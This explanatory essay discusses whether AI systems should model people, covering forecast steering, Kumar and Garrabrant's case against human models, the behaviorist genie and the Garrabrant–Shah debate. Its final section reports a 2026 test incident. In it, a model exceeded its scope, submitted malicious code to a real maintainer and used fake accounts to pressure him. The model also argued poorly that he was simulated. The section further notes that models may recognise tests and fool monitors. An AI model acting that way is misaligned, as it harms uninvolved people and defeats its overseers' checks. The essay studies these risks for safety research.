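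Even when a stable point exists, it may not give the smallest error. With the first reviewer, a forecast of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²). If the assistant instead forecasts certain approval, the reviewer approves 80% of requests and the average squared error falls to 0.20. The forecast is too high, but its error is smaller because it makes the reviewer more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way steering, as opposed to learning.

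Whether a system learns to steer people depends on how it is trained. Ordinary retraining treats last month's decisions as given and doesn't reward the system for having influenced them, but training that rewards accuracy after people react encourages the system to influence those reactions. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* applies this framework to AI systems that only answer questions, and shows that some versions of repeated retraining lead to stable forecasts.

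Retraining can handle mild reactions without any psychology, but it does not show how people would react to a forecast they have never seen. Perdomo and colleagues point out that deploying a model is an intervention in the sense of do(change), so past records alone may be as misleading here as they were about the second quotes. The assistant could learn R by trying different forecasts. With an explicit model, it might need fewer trials. For example, if it knows that a reviewer fears overspending, it can guess before trying a high forecast that this will make them stricter.

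Such a model might also have to track the reviewer's trust, because a reviewer who has seen several bad forecasts may start to ignore them, and R then changes as well. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same forecasting model always produces the same behaviour, much as the theorems about capable agents assume that probabilities never change.

So far, attempts to include these reactions rely largely on simulated people. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers adapt to each new tax policy and periodically vote on who should set it, which the paper presents as a way to reduce the problem Lucas described. *PoliticalSim* (2026) measures how many simulated voters switch sides after an opinion poll. These simulations let behaviour respond to policies and forecasts. But predicting how real taxpayers or voters would respond again requires predicting the effect of a change, and the prediction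 will be wrong if the simulated people are too rational or their actions follow their beliefs too closely.

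## Whether an AI system can do without a model of people

A planner with a bad model of people can waste money or leave a robot stuck in a crowded cafeteria. Some researchers worry more about a planner with a good model, because whatever lets an assistant predict a finance reviewer's decisions could also help it mislead the reviewer. They have asked whether developers could build powerful systems that know very little about people. The theorems about capable agents allow this, since they require an agent to have information about people only if its goals depend on what people do. But a system limited to goals that don't depend on people's behaviour might be of little use, and people might find it harder to supervise.

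### Why a system might be safer without one

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work without models of people, alongside those that rely on them. Their term "human models" covers programs that learn what people want from what they say, do or approve, including reward models, and programs that imitate other aspects of human thinking.

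Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. The developers first test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. Each time it produces a sensible-looking design, with supporting arguments and figures. If the system has no model of people, the developers have good reason to trust a design that looks good to them, because the system could not have aimed at their approval. If it does model people, it may have found a design that suits the people checking it better than it suits the city. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what they know.

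Some invented numbers show what an independent audit is worth. In every row of the table, the auditors approve 90% of the good designs.

| System | Designs that are good | Bad designs that pass | Approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about people | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Models the auditors | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Models the auditors and the passengers | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Knows nothing about people, harder task | 5% | 10% | 32% |

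In the second row the audit is useless, since a design is no more likely to be good after approval than before. The third row shows how the argument can fail. Whether a transit network works depends on its passengers, so a system that predicts where they will travel may produce so many good designs that the city is better off even without a working audit. But the auditors could not confirm the 95% by looking at the designs.

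The last row illustrates a problem that Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. If developers reject every design in which they notice a flaw, adjust the system and try again, they will eventually get a design that passes, perhaps because its flaws are hard to see. This can happen even if the system knows nothing about people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the effect to be weaker in this case, because it operates only from one version of the system to the next, whereas a system that models people can aim for approval in everything it produces.

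An accurate model of people can also make a programming error worse. If a developer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, the system minimises what it should maximise. A system built to solve puzzles would then do badly at them, while one built to satisfy human preferences would have detailed information about how to frustrate them. Even without an error, other actors could try to control a system that cares about human values by threatening the things people value.

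Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that only a small design change separates a system that predicts people well from one that manipulates them. A system can hide its activity or get past security more easily if it can predict which mistakes people make and what they overlook. Similarly, if the purchasing assistant predicts that a second quote raises the chance of approval from 0.4 to 0.8, it has the same reason to invent a quote as to get a real one.

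Another worry is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might have experiences of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated minds "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant think that systems that model people are more likely to create such minds, because a model of a person may share whatever makes people matter morally. How serious this is depends on how a system makes its predictions, since a simulation that reproduced a reviewer's thinking in detail might have experiences, while a stored approval rate of 0.3 does not. Kumar and Garrabrant also think that a planner with goals of its own is slightly more likely to arise inside a system that models people, since people are planners too.

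### A genie that does not study minds

Yudkowsky proposed a compromise in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* that would allow an AI some knowledge of people. A genie, in Bostrom's terminology, is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie, named after Skinner's behaviourism, may model minds only in as much detail as an approved list of models allows. It could still be extremely good with materials and technology. Its designers would hope that limiting its models of minds prevents mind crime, stops the genie from manipulating its programmers, and makes it harder for the genie to improve itself.

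Enforcing the restriction would be hard. The designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person or anything people have partly affected, such as bus timetables, house prices and most things in a city. In a variant for simpler systems, human monitors would approve each new subject before the system could reason about it. According to Arbital, this would take great vigilance, especially if the system asked to model people in some new area every second.

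The restriction might not prevent manipulation either. A system that reasoned about lenient and strict reviewers predicted a reviewer's next answer exactly as well as one that only counted how often the reviewer's answers matched. A genie that had learned only that people approve long explanations could exploit that tendency without modelling anyone's mind. A limit on detail would more plausibly prevent deception tailored to a new situation, where past habits give little guidance.

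Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised two other objections in a comment on the Arbital page. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much ability for safety, which would seem to require a very well-coordinated world and the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier, because a system that becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way. This is a strong reason not to rely on the restriction alone, but a weaker reason not to add it to other precautions. The proposal itself acknowledges that most of the other work of making a genie safe would remain.

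### What tasks reveal about people

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear what to do with a system that knows nothing about people. It might prove theorems or build things atom by atom, but someone would still have to turn what people want into precise tasks. Explicit instructions usually leave out something that matters. An assistant told to buy the cheapest suitable microscope might order one that arrives after the experiment has ended. Developers often let the system fill such gaps by working out what the user meant, which requires a model of the user.

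Tasks also contain information about the people who set them. A transit network's specification may include the distance between stops, which reveals how far people are willing to walk. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant mention research on inferring human preferences from the state of the world. A worn track across a lawn, for example, shows where people want to go.

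Because of this leakage, almost any useful system will probably learn something about people, though not necessarily enough to manipulate anyone. A transit planner, for example, can learn how far passengers will walk without learning what an auditor tends to miss. Kumar and Garrabrant nevertheless recommend choosing early between modelling people very well and not modelling them at all, because a design that needs a model of people needs a good one. The Overcooked experiments support this reasoning, since agents trained with a poor model of people lost much of the benefit of having one.

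### Where Garrabrant and Shah part

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed the question with Garrabrant in February 2021. The edited transcript appears in Bensinger (2021), *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then Garrabrant was less concerned that a system might slip from predicting people into manipulating them, and mainly concerned that its overseers could not tell which it was doing.

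Garrabrant thought that if researchers could inspect a system's internal activity, they might learn, with twenty years of effort, to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a legitimate use of knowledge about people from an attempt to manipulate them. A ban on all reasoning about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

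Shah agreed that the second distinction is harder but was much more optimistic about oversight. Shah also thought that a system's task matters more than its training method. A system that does physics needs to know little about people, even if people help to train it, while one that sells things needs to know a great deal.

Developers can reward a physics system for its results, for example whenever its prediction matches a measurement, and these rewards contain almost no information about people. But if people also judge how the system reached its answer, their judgements contain information about what they notice and approve of. Later in the conversation, Shah guessed that these judgements would multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only 1% for a sales system. The numbers were illustrative, but Shah said that the point was new to them and had softened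 their position.

It also produced the main objection to avoiding models of people. A system can stay ignorant of people only if people largely stop supervising how it reasons, and Shah thinks such supervision could make AI much safer. Without it, the system would have to discover how to reason by something like evolution, which keeps whatever gets results, and people might be unable to follow its reasoning. With supervision, the risk is that the system manipulates its overseers in ways they cannot recognise. Garrabrant accepted that unguided reasoning and manipulation are both real risks and did not claim to know which is greater.

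The balance may also change as systems become more capable. Shah considered a physics system less risky while it was only somewhat more capable than people, because a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can defeat its operators, requires a model of those operators. He was much more afraid of a far more capable physics system, which might seek more resources, discover that people control them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant replied that such a system was never meant to run forever.

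An audience member pointed out that a system might not need to know about humans in particular. If it understood agents in general, it could work out how to attack whoever was running it. Garrabrant found this worrying, though less so than knowledge of people, and did not know whether a very powerful system could avoid such reasoning.

Shah and Garrabrant both thought the approach without models of people would probably fail. Shah thought an approach based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed, and would not have put resources into the one without models of people. Garrabrant knew of no plan that was likely to work, so he wanted research on approaches with different risks, especially neglected ones. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how well people can supervise a system that understands them. They agreed more about what to build, since Shah also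 favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Some later research has followed Shah's route. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, including Shah, call human oversight critical for keeping AI systems safe. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what human evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour, including their mistaken beliefs. If an evaluator praises an answer because they misunderstood it, a system that doesn't account for the misunderstanding will draw the wrong conclusion about what they want. This is a good reason to model evaluators, but doing so gives the system the information that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep from it.

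### Restricted subjects, artificial worlds and filtered data

Developers could try to keep a system ignorant of people by limiting what it works on, where it learns or what data it receives. The leading systems of 2026 are far from ignorant of people, because they learn from enormous amounts of human text.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes "STEM AI", a system confined to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Narrow versions clearly work. Chess programs can ignore people, and Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as superhuman scientific work without a model of people. Shah would still have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because learning from them is so much easier.

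Such a system also could not negotiate or make sense of a vague request. Garrabrant hoped that it might lead to something like reliable brain-scanning technology, but did not know how to get there from answers to mathematical questions. When asked for another example of how it could do enough good to matter, Garrabrant had no good one based on today's physics. There appears to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 of a general scientific system that its developers kept ignorant of people for safety. Language models that prove theorems do not count, because they were first trained on human text.

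The second option is to train a system in virtual environments that a program generates. Kumar and Garrabrant think such a system would be much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video. DORA, which learned Diplomacy through self-play without any human games, did badly when it played with six people. This is a small-scale example, but a system trained in virtual environments would presumably have similar trouble in any job that depends on people's habits.

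A system trained only in generated environments would also have to discover for itself much of what other systems learn from text, including language. If those environments contained other agents, it might learn the general reasoning about agents that worried Garrabrant. Nobody appears to have shown in 2025 or 2026 that this kind of training alone can produce a highly capable general system.

Removing data about people would still leave evidence about them, because people also write the text about other subjects. Karvonen's chess network, for example, learned how skilled players were from records of their moves. A filter that removed novels, emails and psychology textbooks would leave many such clues about the writers of manuals and scientific papers. A filter strict enough to remove those clues as well would leave hardly any text to learn from.

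In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute assessed data removal as a safeguard for protein models whose weights anyone can download. Filtering the training data was effective and mainly affected the abilities it targeted, but the effect did not necessarily survive further training. Knowledge about people would probably be harder to keep out, because it is spread over far more of the data and an assistant would pick it up again from human ratings and its own users. No comparable test of removing data about people seems to exist.

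### Fake accounts in a cybersecurity test

An incident in July 2026 shows how a technical task can come to involve people. The UK's AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

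*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The assigned goal did not mention a maintainer, but the model's plan depended on a maintainer's decision. Shah's claim that the task determines how much a system models people may well hold for a system trained only on that task. But a model trained on human text can use its knowledge of people in any task where reaching its goal depends on a person. Limiting such a model to technical work therefore does not keep people out of its plans, especially if it can contact them.

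Fake accounts are useful only if apparent support from other people can influence a maintainer. The model must have contained some information about this influence, so the case is evidence of an implicit model of people. But it doesn't indicate that the model represented this maintainer's beliefs or estimated the chance of success. Human attackers also use fake accounts, so a model trained on human text could repeat the trick without working out why it succeeds.

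Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with 16 edits it still continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

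Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use such assistants have these files too. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported that conclusion. They suspect that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it finish the task.

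The main fault therefore does not seem to have been an inability to recognise a real person. Models that correctly stated what a character believed could also fail to act on that knowledge, but here the failure was much more serious. More knowledge of people might not have prevented the attack. A system that knew nothing about people could hardly have thought of using fake accounts, but it also could not have recognised that the maintainer was a person an attack would harm.

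The investigation partly supports both sides of the argument about oversight. A monitor that read a similar model's reasoning might miss an attack, because the reasoning would describe the target as part of the exercise. But the investigators could not have analysed the incident without access to the model's reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, and the results showed how a system's knowledge of its examiners can weaken an audit. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested for alignment in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether the newer models have become safer or better at recognising what the testers are looking for.
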